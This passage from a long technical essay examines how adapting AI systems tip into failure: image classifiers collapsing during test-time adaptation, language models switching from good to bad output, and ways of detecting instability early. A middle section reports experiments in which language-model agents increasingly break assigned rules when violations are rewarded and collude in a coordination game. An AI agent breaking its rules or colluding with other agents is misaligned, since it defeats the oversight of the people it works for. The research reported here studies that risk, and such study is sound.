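This often helps at first, because in mild fog the class that the model favours is still usually the correct one. The trouble is that the objective strengthens wrong predictions too. Suppose there are two classes and the model gives an image the score z, so that the probability of the first class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the entropy is then

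dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

Each update moves z against this slope to lower the entropy, so a positive score rises and a negative score falls. This makes the model more certain of the class it already favours, whether or not that class is correct. A model that assigned every image to the same class with complete certainty would have zero entropy, the lowest possible value, so by this measure it would be as good as a perfect classifier.

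### Smooth change over 7.5 million images

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested how such models behave over long periods. They took photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and applied two artificial corruptions, such as blur and snow, to each one. One corruption fades in small steps while the other grows stronger, and then a third begins to replace the second. To keep the difficulty constant, they measured an unadapted network's accuracy on each combination, using more than 463 million corrupted images, and chose sequences of combinations along which that accuracy stays nearly the same. Harder images therefore cannot explain a fall in an adapting model's accuracy.

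The benchmark has an easy, a medium and a hard level, on which the unadapted network is about 34%, 17% and 2% accurate. It also has three speeds, with 1,000 (the fastest), 2,000 or 5,000 images per step. On the medium level, a transition from one corruption to the next takes about 34 steps on average, or about 34,000 images at the fastest speed and 170,000 at the slowest. Each combination of level and speed is run with three random orders of the corruptions, for a total of 27 runs of about 7.5 million images each.

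Press and colleagues say that a model has collapsed if its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted network. Their results, averaged over all three speeds, include these:

| Method | What carries over from batch to batch | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted network | Nothing | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch statistics only | Nothing | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | Weights trained on entropy | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
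| CoTTA | Weights trained on a second model's predictions, with 0.1% restored at each step | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | Weights trained only on confident and varied predictions | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | As ETA, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | As ETA, with all weights restored every 1,000 batches | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent collapsed on every level. ETA improved on the unadapted network on the easy level but was almost useless on the medium one. The method that only rescales signals within each batch never collapsed. It carries no state from one batch to the next, so it cannot fall behind or accumulate errors. EATA's penalty protected this network but not all others. When Press and colleagues applied EATA to a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the transformer's accuracy on the medium level was 38.5%, compared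 with 42.0% without adaptation.

ETA had looked safe on an older benchmark of 750,000 images, which switches abruptly between corruptions at their greatest strength. Its accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted network. Press and colleagues consider the newer benchmark's medium level, at its middle speed, roughly comparable in difficulty and pace, although its changes are smooth. If sudden change were what ruins ETA, the older benchmark should have been more dangerous. Instead, ETA failed under smooth change that lasted ten times as long.

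### Collapse under constant conditions

Press and colleagues also reproduced the collapse in a tiny model whose inputs did not drift. The model sorts points in a plane into two classes. They trained it on clean data, rotated the data slightly, added noise, and then minimised the entropy of its predictions on this fixed set for 60,000 steps. With moderate noise, its accuracy rose and stayed high. With about six times as much noise, added nearly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes, its accuracy rose at first but then collapsed. The model could make more confident predictions by relying on the noise, so the entropy kept falling as the predictions got worse.

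The collapse in this example cannot be rate-induced, because the input has no rate of change. In the noisier case, the accurate state is not an equilibrium of the frozen system, and the model only passes through it on the way to lower entropy. The model collapses because many small updates accumulate, each pushing it in a harmful direction and making the next more likely to do the same.

Accumulation does not always end in collapse. The model with moderate noise stayed accurate throughout the experiment. Tent also processed 100 million images from a version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, without collapsing. Whether the frozen system is stable therefore depends on the data and the network.

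The tiny model's weights grew as it adapted, so Press and colleagues looked for the same growth in a full-sized network running ETA on the medium level. They found it in every layer, but it became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so an operator tracking weight size would have learned of the failure too late. Press and colleagues conclude that restraining the weights is not enough to prevent collapse.

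### Resets as a remedy

The simplest remedy, RDumb, worked best. It runs ETA and restores the original weights at fixed intervals. On corruptions that Press and colleagues had set aside for tuning, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 batches and 46.7% with one every 1,000. It was still 46.4% with one every 2,000, so the exact interval matters little in that upper range. Resets lose little accuracy because ETA needs only about 200 batches, or 12,500 images, to reach its best accuracy on a new corruption, and its accuracy then declines more slowly than it rose.

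A fixed schedule takes no account of how the model is doing. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset the model when its predictions concentrate on a few classes. They average its class scores over a batch, convert the result into probabilities q_c, and calculate

C = Σ q_c ln q_c

C is about −6.9 when the probabilities are spread evenly over 1,000 classes and 0 when one class has all the probability. A reset happens when C rises above a running average of its earlier values. Each reset restores at least half of the layers, starting with those nearest the output, where earlier research found that damage from wrong labels begins. A penalty then pulls important weights back toward their past averages so the model does not lose everything it learned. On the hard level, ETA was 0.3% accurate without resets, 9.8% with a reset every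 1,000 batches and 17.1% with adaptive resets.

Resetting a model too late can be worse than not resetting it at all. In a test that repeated four corruptions 20 times, ETA averaged 35.9% without resets and 36.9% with the adaptive reset method. When Lim and colleagues delayed the resets, the average fell to 28.3%. The method had stored damaged weights during the delay and then used them to guide later training.

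*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) uses different triggers. One version restores all the weights when the entropy of the predictions moves more than a set number of standard deviations from its recent average; 2.5 worked best. Another responds to changes in the predicted class probabilities.

Restoring the original weights would also rescue a model that had fallen too far behind a fast drift, so the success of resets does not show whether accumulation or speed caused the collapse.

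### Accuracy at three speeds

Lim and colleagues report every run separately, so the speeds can be compared. The figures below are averages over the three orders of corruptions.

| Level and method | 1,000 images per step (fastest) | 2,000 | 5,000 (slowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, unadapted | 16.9% | 16.8% | 16.9% |
| Medium, ETA | 17.9% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| Medium, ETA with periodic resets | 37.7% | 39.5% | 41.1% |
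| Medium, ETA with adaptive resets | 40.0% | 41.8% | 43.9% |
| Hard, unadapted | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Hard, ETA | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Hard, CoTTA | 1.9% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Hard, RMT | 12.8% | 11.0% | 6.0% |
| Hard, ETA with periodic resets | 8.0% | 9.8% | 11.5% |
| Hard, ETA with adaptive resets | 15.5% | 16.8% | 19.0% |

Models with resets are a few points more accurate when the drift is slower, as would be expected from ordinary lag. The results in Mishra, from runs of one million images on the medium level, show the same pattern. With a reset every 1,000 batches, accuracy was 37.4% at the fastest speed, 42.7% at the middle one and 44.7% at the slowest. Resets triggered by entropy raised these figures by 5.7, 1.5 and 0.5 points. They probably help most under fast drift because, at the fastest speed, almost two complete transitions pass in the 1,000 batches (64,000 images) between scheduled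 resets.

Without resets, the pattern was different. ETA collapsed on the hard level at all three speeds and did no better when the drift was slow. RMT, which learns from the predictions of a slowly updated copy of itself, lost more than half its accuracy as the drift slowed. CoTTA was slightly better than the unadapted network at the fastest speed and slightly worse at the slowest. Rate-induced tipping would normally produce the opposite trend, although some systems tip at one speed and survive a faster one.

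Accumulation explains these results better. At every speed, a run has about 7.5 million images and so about 117,000 updates. If the damage grows with the number of updates, it should be roughly as bad at every speed, as it was for ETA. Slow drift could do more harm, because the model stays with each corruption for longer and makes more updates in the same direction before conditions change. That would fit the results for RMT and CoTTA, but Lim and colleagues did not test it.

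On the medium level, ETA's accuracy depended more on the order of the corruptions than on the speed. At the slowest speed, it was 3.4% with one order and 28.4% with another.

Another of their tests showed the model the same sequence of clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches 20 times. ETA's accuracy fell from 41.2% on the first pass to 37.0% on the tenth and 34.2% on the last. The conditions and the pace of change were the same on every pass, so the decline must come from accumulated updates. When the test repeated four kinds of image corruption instead, ETA's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 35.8%, so accumulated updates can also help.

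These comparisons are not the same-path, different-speed test. All runs have the same length, so those on the medium level contain about 220 transitions at the fastest speed and about 44 at the slowest. The runs also do not hold the final conditions constant to see whether a model recovers. The range of speeds is narrow, and even the fastest transition on the medium level takes nearly three times as many images as ETA typically needs to adapt to a new corruption from scratch. The self-labelling example in the previous section, which has a critical step size, suggests that much faster drift could still cause a separate, rate-induced failure.

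The papers' results also differ, and the difference is unexplained. On the medium level, ETA was 1.1% accurate in the experiments of Press and colleagues and 19.0% accurate in those of Lim and colleagues. On the hard level, EATA was 8.7% accurate in the experiments of Press and colleagues but only 0.8% accurate in those of Lim and colleagues. The two groups used different software, and Press and colleagues changed how EATA calculates its penalty. Differences like these can determine whether a method collapses within 7.5 million images, so comparing speeds within one paper is safer than comparing them across papers.

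On this evidence, accumulated self-reinforcement caused the collapses, while speed made the surviving models somewhat less accurate. Holding one corruption constant for 7.5 million images in a full-sized network would test this directly. If the network collapsed, that would confirm that drift isn't necessary for collapse. If it stayed accurate under each constant corruption but failed when the corruptions changed, speed would again be a serious candidate for the cause.

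### Tipping within a conversation

A language model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, but the text of the conversation so far, including the model's own output, serves as its state. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, propose that this text can switch a model from good output to bad. For example, an answer might begin by describing the Earth as round and then call it flat.

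Their account centres on attention, the mechanism that combines information from earlier text when a language model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word). They reduce the whole model to one attention step. Three vectors represent the prompt (A), typical good content (B) and typical bad content (D). The attention step averages the vectors in the conversation so far, giving more weight to those that match the latest token, and produces a context vector c. The model continues with bad content if

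c·D > c·B

where the dot product measures how strongly two vectors align.

Suppose A·B is greater than A·D, so that the output starts out good. Each good token joins the conversation and pulls c toward B. If B·B is greater than B·D, this keeps the output good. But if

B·D > B·B

each good token adds more support for bad content than for good, and eventually this outweighs the influence of the prompt. The inequality can hold only if D is a longer vector than B, so it depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. The number of good tokens before the switch is

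n* = Σᵢ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) e^(Pᵢ·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B/T)]

rounded up to a whole number. The Pᵢ are the vectors in the conversation before the good output begins, and T is a constant that depends on the model's design. The numerator is the head start that the earlier text gives to good content, and the denominator is how much of it each good token uses up. If the numerator is negative, the output is bad from the start.

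Johnson and Huo illustrate the formula with A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5), in a conversation that contains A twice with two pieces of other content in between. With T = 1, the formula gives a switch after one good token if that content is (0.2, 0.2), which points roughly toward D, and after four if it is (−0.2, −0.2). Earlier content can therefore bring the switch forward or delay it.

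They tested the formula on six small models with 124 to 410 million parameters, including GPT-2. Excluding control prompts, this gave 18 combinations of model and prompt. Two were too close to call, and the formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 15 of the other 16. They also compared the vector-based measure of bad content with a separate reading of whole sentences, and the two matched in 16 of the 18 cases. Both mismatches involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", where the individual words resemble bad content but the sentence is correct.

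This is weaker support for delayed tipping than it appears, because always predicting an immediate switch would have been right in 13 of the 18 cases. An immediate switch depends only on the prompt, so it is a level effect. Few of the cases tested whether good output can gradually bring on bad output. The models are also very small by current standards. For a larger one, Johnson and Huo cite a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found harmful content in 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o responses to high-risk prompts. They argue that the pattern of responses fits their formula, but they could not calculate n* without the model's internal vectors. They also accept that safety training could, in principle, move B and D far enough apart to make good output permanently stable for a given topic.

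The formula counts tokens and adds up the influence of earlier content, but it has no term for how quickly the content or the subject changed. A delayed switch of this kind would result from accumulation.

### Agents that learn from rewarded violations

An agent that keeps a record of its decisions accumulates experience over much longer than one conversation. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated whether such experience can undo an agent's training to follow rules. They describe the change as a phase transition from behaviour governed by training to behaviour governed by immediate rewards.

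In their main experiment, an agent plays a role with a rule attached. For example, a baker must buy flour only from Store A, although Store B is cheaper. Breaking the rule always earns the higher reward, a setup that represents a lapse in supervision. The agent decides once in each of six rounds, and its prompt contains all its previous decisions and rewards. The weights do not change between rounds.

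Han and colleagues tested two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also trained versions of each to follow the rules, using either DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, or GRPO, which reinforces the better answers within a group. These are the shares of 64 test prompts on which the agents broke the rule:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
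| Qwen3-8B | 42.2% | 46.9% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with DPO | 29.7% | 28.1% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with GRPO | 23.4% | 40.6% | 46.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0% | 64.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with DPO | 18.8% | 35.9% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO | 7.8% | 15.6% | 20.3% |

Experience weakened the effect of training but did not erase it. After six rounds, Llama with GRPO still broke the rule far less often than the original model did in its first round. The figures are weak evidence of a tipping threshold. In four of the six rows, more than half of the increase in violations came between the first two rounds, and the violation rate then rose more slowly. A system approaching a threshold would more typically change little at first and then quickly. The averages could still hide sudden switches on individual prompts. To look for a threshold, one could start agents with different mixtures of rewarded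 and unrewarded violations and see whether their behavior diverges or converges.

In another experiment, agents based on Qwen3-8B could solve mathematics problems by plain reasoning, at a cost of one unit, or with a tool, at a cost of three. They solved more and more easy problems before attempting hard ones. Over four rounds, the version trained with GRPO went from using the tool 8% of the time to never using it, and its accuracy on hard problems fell from 83% to 54%. Han and colleagues call this alignment tipping too, and suggest that practice on easy problems encouraged shallow reasoning as well as less tool use. Shallow reasoning would have to account for most of the decline, because losing the tool explains at most 8 of the 29 points, even if every abandoned use would have produced a correct answer.

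A threshold is easier to see when agents influence each other. In one coordination game, language-model agents choose whether to collude, and colluding benefits them only if enough of them do it. In one run with eight agents and a required minimum of four, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When early attempts failed, collusion declined, often to almost nothing by the last round. Similar groups can therefore end up in opposite states depending on what happens at the start. The game's rules build in this threshold, so the result shows that the agents respond to such incentives, but it doesn't show that thresholds are common in real deployments.

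Han and colleagues also had groups of eight agents bargain over a number, with some agents trained to raise it and the rest to lower it. Agents broke their instructions more often when one side was heavily outnumbered. The original Qwen3-4B-Thinking model broke them more often over the six rounds, with most of the increase right after the first. GPT-4.1-mini followed its role better at first, but its violations often rose faster from about the third round. Violations stayed consistently low in the version of Qwen trained with DPO, so trained behavior can sometimes withstand this pressure.

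Similar effects occur in agents built on larger models. Shao et al. (2026), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that safety alignment can deteriorate as agents accumulate memories, and observed risks from self-improvement even in agents built on Gemini-2.5-Pro.

Han and colleagues did not vary the speed of an outside change in any of their experiments. The reward for breaking a rule is higher from the first round, so the agents face one abrupt change and then constant conditions. A test for rate-induced tipping would raise that reward by the same total amount over 6 rounds in some runs and over 60 in others, and then hold it constant. All runs would need the same total number of rounds, because otherwise the agents in the slower ones would also gain more experience.

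### Level, rate, noise or accumulation

The table classifies these cases along with the main ones from earlier sections. The classifications are inferred from the experiments, and several are provisional.

| Case | Most likely effect | Deciding evidence or missing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed network that fails after a year of good accuracy (Vela and colleagues) | Level | The model has no state that could lag. Missing: the same changes at different speeds |
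| Two-unit network that cannot specialise (Straat and colleagues) | Rate | It specialises when the teacher stands still but not above a critical drift rate. The failure is reversible |
| Self-training that fails on one large rotation but succeeds in small steps (Kumar and colleagues) | Rate, provisionally | The end point is the same in both cases. Missing: intermediate speeds and a long hold at the end |
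| Image classifiers that collapse during test-time adaptation | Accumulation | ETA collapses at all three speeds on the hard level, and a tiny model collapses without drift. Missing: one constant corruption for millions of images in a full-sized network |
| Lower accuracy under faster drift in classifiers with resets | Rate, as lag without tipping | Accuracy falls by a few points and the models do not collapse |
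| Language model whose output is bad from the start | Level | The prompt alone determines the outcome |
| Language model that switches after a run of good output | Accumulation | The formula counts tokens. Missing: more delayed cases, and the same content introduced at different speeds |
| Mixed results when the same borderline prompt runs repeatedly | Noise | Random choice of tokens can decide a close competition. Missing: internal measurements in large models |
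| Single agents that break rules more often with experience | Accumulation | Violations rise while the task and rewards stay the same. Missing: rewards that change at different speeds |
| Agents that stop using a costly tool | Accumulation | Use falls as easy problems accumulate. Missing: a test that separates the loss of the tool from poorer reasoning |
| Collusion that spreads through a group or dies out | Noise, which imitation amplifies | Early choices lead to opposite outcomes. Missing: many repeated runs from the same first round |
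| Agents that abandon their side in group bargaining | Level and accumulation | Violations depend on the balance between the sides and, in some models, rise over the rounds. Missing: a balance that shifts at different speeds |

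## What linear stability checks and slowing-down indicators show

Researchers could classify the failures in the previous section only after they had happened. Operators would rather detect such failures in advance, and there are two established methods for trying. The linear stability check measures how fast a system recovers from a small disturbance while its input is held fixed. Slowing-down indicators estimate the same recovery rate from the random fluctuations of a running system. Climate scientists and ecologists rely on the indicators because they can't hold the inputs to a system such as an ocean fixed.

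### Estimating recovery from noise

Let θ be the recovery rate, which is the eigenvalue with its sign reversed, so that the recovery time is 1/θ. Near a stable state, random kicks keep displacing the system and the restoring pull keeps bringing it back. If δ is the displacement, then

dδ = −θδ dt + √(2D) dW

where D is the strength of the noise and dW is a random kick with variance dt.

Two effects compete to set the variance V of the displacement. During a short time dt, the pull multiplies every displacement by 1 − θdt, which lowers the variance by 2θV dt. The kicks raise it by 2D dt. The variance therefore changes at the rate

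dV/dt = −2θV + 2D

and settles at V = D/θ.

The second indicator is the lag-one autocorrelation, which is the correlation between one measurement and the next, taken a time Δt later. Here "lag" means one measurement step, not the distance to the moving equilibrium. During Δt, the pull shrinks a displacement to a fraction exp(−θΔt) of its size, and the new kicks are independent of the old displacement, so the correlation is exp(−θΔt).

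Both indicators rise when θ falls, and θ falls to zero at a bifurcation. In the simplest example, dx/dt = u + x², a stable state exists while u is negative, and its recovery rate is θ = 2√(−u). As u rises from −1 to −0.25 and then to −0.01, θ falls from 2 to 1 and then to 0.2, so the variance doubles and then reaches ten times its original value. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) shows that the variance grows as 1/√(−u) in this case and as 1/(−u) near several other common bifurcations.

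The autocorrelation depends on how often the operator takes measurements. If the recovery rate θ falls from 2 to 1, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.61 with one measurement every 0.5 time units, the original recovery time. With 50 measurements in that time, it rises only from 0.980 to 0.990, and with one measurement every ten recovery times, it stays close to zero. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, therefore prefer to convert the autocorrelation a back into a recovery rate, θ = −ln(a)/Δt, which does not depend on the sampling interval Δt.

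### The standard model at rest and in motion

In the standard model, the recovery rate is 2 at every fixed input but 2√(1 − r) around the path the system follows under steady drift. Noise disturbs the system on that path, so the indicators reflect the lower rate. The table compares the two rates and gives the resulting indicators for D = 0.008 and one measurement every 0.5 time units.

| Drift rate r | θ at fixed input | θ around the actual path | Variance | Autocorrelation |
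|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.004 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.0057 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.61 |
| 0.96 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.82 |

In this model the distance left to the boundary is also 2√(1 − r), so it falls from 2 to 0.4 along with θ. This match is a coincidence of the equation and need not hold in other systems. At r = 0.96 a typical fluctuation is about 0.14, a third of the remaining distance. Kramers' formula gives roughly one escape every 60 time units, so noise may well tip the system before the drift reaches the critical rate.

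If the drift speeds up gradually, the indicators pass through the values in the table from top to bottom. Ritchie and Sieber point out that, in the moving coordinate, a slowly increasing drift rate amounts to a slow passage through an ordinary saddle-node bifurcation. The usual slowing-down warning then appears because the system is approaching that bifurcation, although the frozen system never loses any stability.

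A sudden increase in the drift rate r gives no such warning. Suppose r jumps from 0.5 to 1.1. Until the jump, θ is constant at 1.41 and the fluctuations show no sign of the coming change. After the jump, recovery weakens and vanishes within 3.6 time units, and the system reaches the frozen threshold at about 7.6 units. The drift is above the critical rate throughout this period, so the weakening starts only after the critical rate has been exceeded.

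Such jumps can come from another system. Ashwin and colleagues (2025) study a slow system whose output drives a faster one. When the slow system tips, the faster one's input suddenly starts changing more quickly. If the faster system tips during that transition, the warning of its tipping typically lasts no longer than the transition, even when the original cause built up over a much longer period. A model that trains on another model's output could be in the same position, though nobody appears to have tested this.

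### A ramp just below the critical speed

In their classification of three kinds of tipping, Ashwin and colleagues noted that noise-induced and rate-induced tipping require no change of stability, so there was "no reason to assume" that indicators designed for bifurcations would give useful predictions. They made an exception for steady drift that reduces to a bifurcation in a moving coordinate. A ramp that speeds up and then stops does not reduce to one, and Ritchie and Sieber examined how the indicators behave in that case.

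In the standard model with a total rise of 3 and a ramp speed of ε = 1.25, slightly below the critical 4/3, the drift rate peaks at 2.81 at time t = 0. The system would recover without noise, but about 36% of runs escape when noise of strength D = 0.008 is added.

Before the ramp, the variance is 0.004 and the autocorrelation is 0.98 for measurements 0.01 time units apart, as the formulas predict. At t = 0, when the drift is fastest, the autocorrelation has just begun to rise, and the variance rises noticeably only after that. Both indicators still increase before the most likely time of tipping, because escapes are most frequent at about t = 1.5, when the input has completed more than 99% of its rise.

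The variance equation explains much of this delay. At exactly the critical speed, the system follows the path y = tanh(2t) in the moving coordinate, and its recovery rate along that path is θ = −2 tanh(2t). This rate is positive before t = 0, zero at t = 0 and negative afterwards, when disturbances grow instead of shrinking. Putting it into dV/dt = −2θV + 2D gives

V = D cosh²(2t) [1 + tanh(2t)]

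The variance is only 14% above its starting value half a time unit before the fastest drift. It has doubled by t = 0, and half a unit later it is more than eight times its starting value. In their later paper, Ritchie and Sieber describe the indicators as increasing before the closest encounter with the critical rate, which fits only the small, early part of this rise.

Ritchie and Sieber found that, for ramp speeds from 1.05 to 1.25 and a range of noise levels, the most likely escape path ends 1.7 to 3.5 time units after the drift is fastest. The escapes come late because runs leave the threshold slowly, as they do without noise. Weaker noise delays them further.

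Their result is weaker as practical evidence than as theory. They calculated the indicators from the probability distribution of all possible runs, which an operator watching one system does not have. The calculation also includes runs that have already crossed the threshold but not yet moved far past it, so part of the late increase comes from runs that are already tipping. Narrowing the range of states they included changed the size of the increase but not when it began. The interval between the fastest drift and the most likely time of escape is also only 1.5 time units, or three recovery times.

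A system can tip without any loss of stability that a check at fixed input would detect. In the standard model, that check gives the same result from beginning to end. Fluctuations in the running system can reveal weakening recovery when the drift speeds up slowly. They reveal it late on a short ramp, and they give no warning before the drift rate jumps suddenly past its critical value.

### How long the record must be

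An indicator estimated from a finite record is itself uncertain. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, work out how long a window T the observer needs to distinguish a recovery rate θ from an earlier rate θ₀. For the variance,

T > 2q² [(θ/√θ₀ + θ₀/√θ) / (θ₀ − θ)]²

and for the autocorrelation,

T > 2q² [(√θ₀ + √θ) / (θ₀ − θ)]² / a₀²

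where a₀ is the original autocorrelation and q is the required number of standard errors.

In the standard model with q = 2 and closely spaced measurements, detecting a fall in θ from 2 to 1 requires a window of about 59 time units for the variance and 49 for the autocorrelation. Detecting a fall to 0.4 requires about 37 and 14. For a system that recovers in a week, 59 time units is more than two years. Ritchie and Sieber's ramp completes the middle 80% of its rise in 1.2 time units, so no single record of it could establish a warning.

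Slowing-down indicators can also fail close to a bifurcation. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen studied sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 as a proxy for the strength of the Atlantic circulation, using 50-year windows. In their model, variance is useful only in the middle of the approach to the bifurcation. Before that, the change in variance is too small to detect in 50 years, and closer to the bifurcation, noise would on average tip the system in less than 50 years.

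They found variance the more reliable indicator for their monthly data, but Pavithran and Sujith (2021) found the opposite in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*. They heated a wire mesh inside a metre-long air duct, which undergoes a bifurcation at a heating power of about 600 watts and begins to produce loud, steady oscillations. They raised the voltage at different speeds and recorded the pressure 10,000 times a second. Autocorrelation rose well before the oscillations began, but variance rose only at about their onset. One possible reason for the disagreement, based on the second window formula, is that coarse sampling lowers a₀, which lengthens the record needed to use autocorrelation.

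Pavithran and Sujith also found that the warning time shrinks as the voltage rises faster, following an inverse power law. Faster heating delayed the oscillations to higher power, but this did not give more time to act. At 120 millivolts per second, the oscillations began about 470 watts beyond the bifurcation. At the fastest rates, they began only after the heating had stopped increasing.

Before calculating variance or autocorrelation, the observer must remove the movement of the equilibrium, because a trend in the data would otherwise count as variance. This step, called detrending, can also remove part of the warning signal. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, simulated 10,000 runs of a system whose input passes through a bifurcation in 15 time units. Across all the runs together, variance and autocorrelation rose steeply, but only long after the input had passed the bifurcation.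 Within single runs, they rose much less in sliding windows two time units wide, even after Lohmann had subtracted the exact trend. Someone who did not know the trend might instead fit a straight line in each window. Doing so weakened the increases further, because the line also absorbs the slow fluctuations that contain the warning signal.

### False alarms

Since V = D/θ, doubling the noise raises the variance as much as halving the recovery rate does. An AI operator tracking daily accuracy could easily mistake extra noise for slower recovery. At 90% accuracy, a day with 400 labelled examples has a sampling error of 1.5 percentage points. If traffic falls to 200 examples a day, the sampling variance doubles although the model has not changed.

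In the simple model, autocorrelation does not depend on D, so comparing the two indicators helps. The comparison is not conclusive, because the noise may be correlated over time. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, if the properties of such noise change, both indicators can rise even in a purely linear system, which has no tipping threshold.

Masuda's remedy is to fit the increase with both a straight line and a curve that goes to infinity at some future input value, and to raise an alarm only if the curve fits much better three times in a row. In 100 simulated runs of a system with two stable states, the method detected the approaching bifurcation every time. Its estimates of where the bifurcation lay were only moderately accurate, and early alarms tended to place it too soon. The method also used 100 measurements at each input value with the system settled, which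 a fast drift would not allow.

A correct reading of the trend can still cause a false alarm if the input turns back. Near a saddle-node bifurcation, the squared recovery rate θ² falls roughly in a straight line over time, so extending the line to zero gives a predicted tipping date. Ashwin and colleagues (2025) tested this on a system with a critical input level of 2. When the input rose and stayed up, the forecasts were good shortly before tipping but deteriorated quickly at longer range. The forecasts were substantially worse when the input peaked at 1.5 or 2.5 and then returned, because recovery weakens on the way to both peaks.

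Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used a related extrapolation to predict, with 95% confidence, that the Atlantic circulation will collapse between 2037 and 2109. Lohmann objects that such fits hide the uncertainty that comes from assuming a particular model and a particular course of the input. The interval assumes that the circulation is approaching a saddle-node bifurcation, and a rate-induced collapse would not follow the same timetable.

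### Missed alarms

The indicators can also give no warning when a bifurcation is close. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* reports no consistent increase in either indicator over various 300-year periods before the Atlantic circulation collapsed in a climate simulation. In another climate model, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found up to 250 years of warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring, and the strength of the signal varied by latitude.

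Whether a warning appears depends partly on what the observer measures. In a system with many variables, recovery usually weakens in only a few directions, and a quantity that barely responds to movement in those directions will show almost no change. Lohmann notes that the total volume of water the circulation carries gives no warning in several models, although it clearly distinguishes the normal state from the collapsed one. An AI system's overall accuracy might likewise show clearly that the system has failed but give no warning beforehand, because averaging can hide a weakening that affects one group of inputs.

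A second slow process can hide the one that leads to tipping. Ashwin and colleagues added a stable variable with a nearly constant recovery rate to their example. For most of the run, this variable recovered more slowly than the original one, so the estimated recovery rate barely changed until shortly before tipping. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) likewise finds that the indicators may appear only very close to the bifurcation, even when the tipping mechanism is unchanged.

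A more basic difficulty for AI systems is that even a perfect measurement of recovery around the actual path may not show how close the critical rate is. The two invented examples from earlier sections illustrate this. The standard model's pull weakens smoothly, which provides a warning. In the self-labelling classifier, J stays at 0 for small errors at every drift speed up to the critical one, so there is no such weakening. In the bank's fraud filter, J rises from 0 to one half when the drift passes 20 euros per retraining interval, then stays at one half until the filter fails at 40.

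### Testing recovery on a deployed model

Unlike a climate scientist, an operator of an AI system can copy the system and test its recovery directly, without relying on natural fluctuations. This procedure is inferred from the theory, and it applies only to adapting systems, since a fixed model has no recovery to measure.

1. Copy everything the system carries forward, including weights, memory, stored training data and the internal state of the training algorithm.
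2. Disturb one copy slightly, for instance by changing its weights or adding a few false records to its memory.
3. Give both copies the same inputs in the same order, with the same random seeds, and let both continue to adapt.
4. After each update, measure how much their outputs differ on a separate set of test inputs. The ratio of one difference to the previous one estimates J.

To check recovery at fixed input, the operator repeatedly feeds both copies data from a single period. To measure recovery around the actual path, the operator feeds them the live, drifting data. In the standard model at r = 0.75, a small difference between the copies would halve in 0.35 time units in the first test and 0.69 in the second. Comparing the two shows how much the drift has weakened recovery. Because the copies follow the same moving path and experience the same noise, the operator doesn't need to detrend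 the data or collect a long record. It is better to test several different disturbances, because any single one may miss the direction in which recovery is weakening.

Each copy's decisions must also affect the data it learns from. If the bank replays the labels that its live filter collected, the disturbed filter will learn from payments it would have blocked, and it will seem to recover better than it would in practice. A valid test needs the labels that each copy's own decisions would have produced, which can come from a simulation or from a small share of real traffic.

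The closest published tests disturb networks during training. In *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026), researchers amplified an image classifier's training updates for several steps and tracked its recovery on separate probe data in 20 runs. Without intervention, the error jumped and then fell slowly, at speeds that varied widely between runs. A controller that monitored the probe data limited the damage and shortened the recovery. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), researchers temporarily switched off parts of a training method that keep a network's internal representations from collapsing. Once these parts were restored, networks recovered from gradual deterioration, but those that had failed catastrophically did not recover within eight passes through the data. The paper suggests, but does not firmly conclude, that the failed networks had crossed into another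 basin of attraction. Neither experiment varied the speed of an outside change.

The second experiment also shows why the size of the disturbance matters. Testers can measure the recovery rate with small disturbances, then use progressively larger ones to find how far away the threshold is. In the self-labelling example, the recovery rate does not indicate any danger when the classes move by 0.8 per round. But if someone shifts the boundary backwards by 0.3 just before the model labels the new items, some items get the wrong label and the boundary permanently stops moving. If the classes were not moving, the model would recover from any shift smaller than 1.

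## What level-based drift alarms show

The monitors that large cloud platforms provide compare recent data with a reference and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds a limit. They do not measure recovery. This suits a fixed model better than an adapting system, which can also fail because conditions change too fast.

### What operators monitor by default

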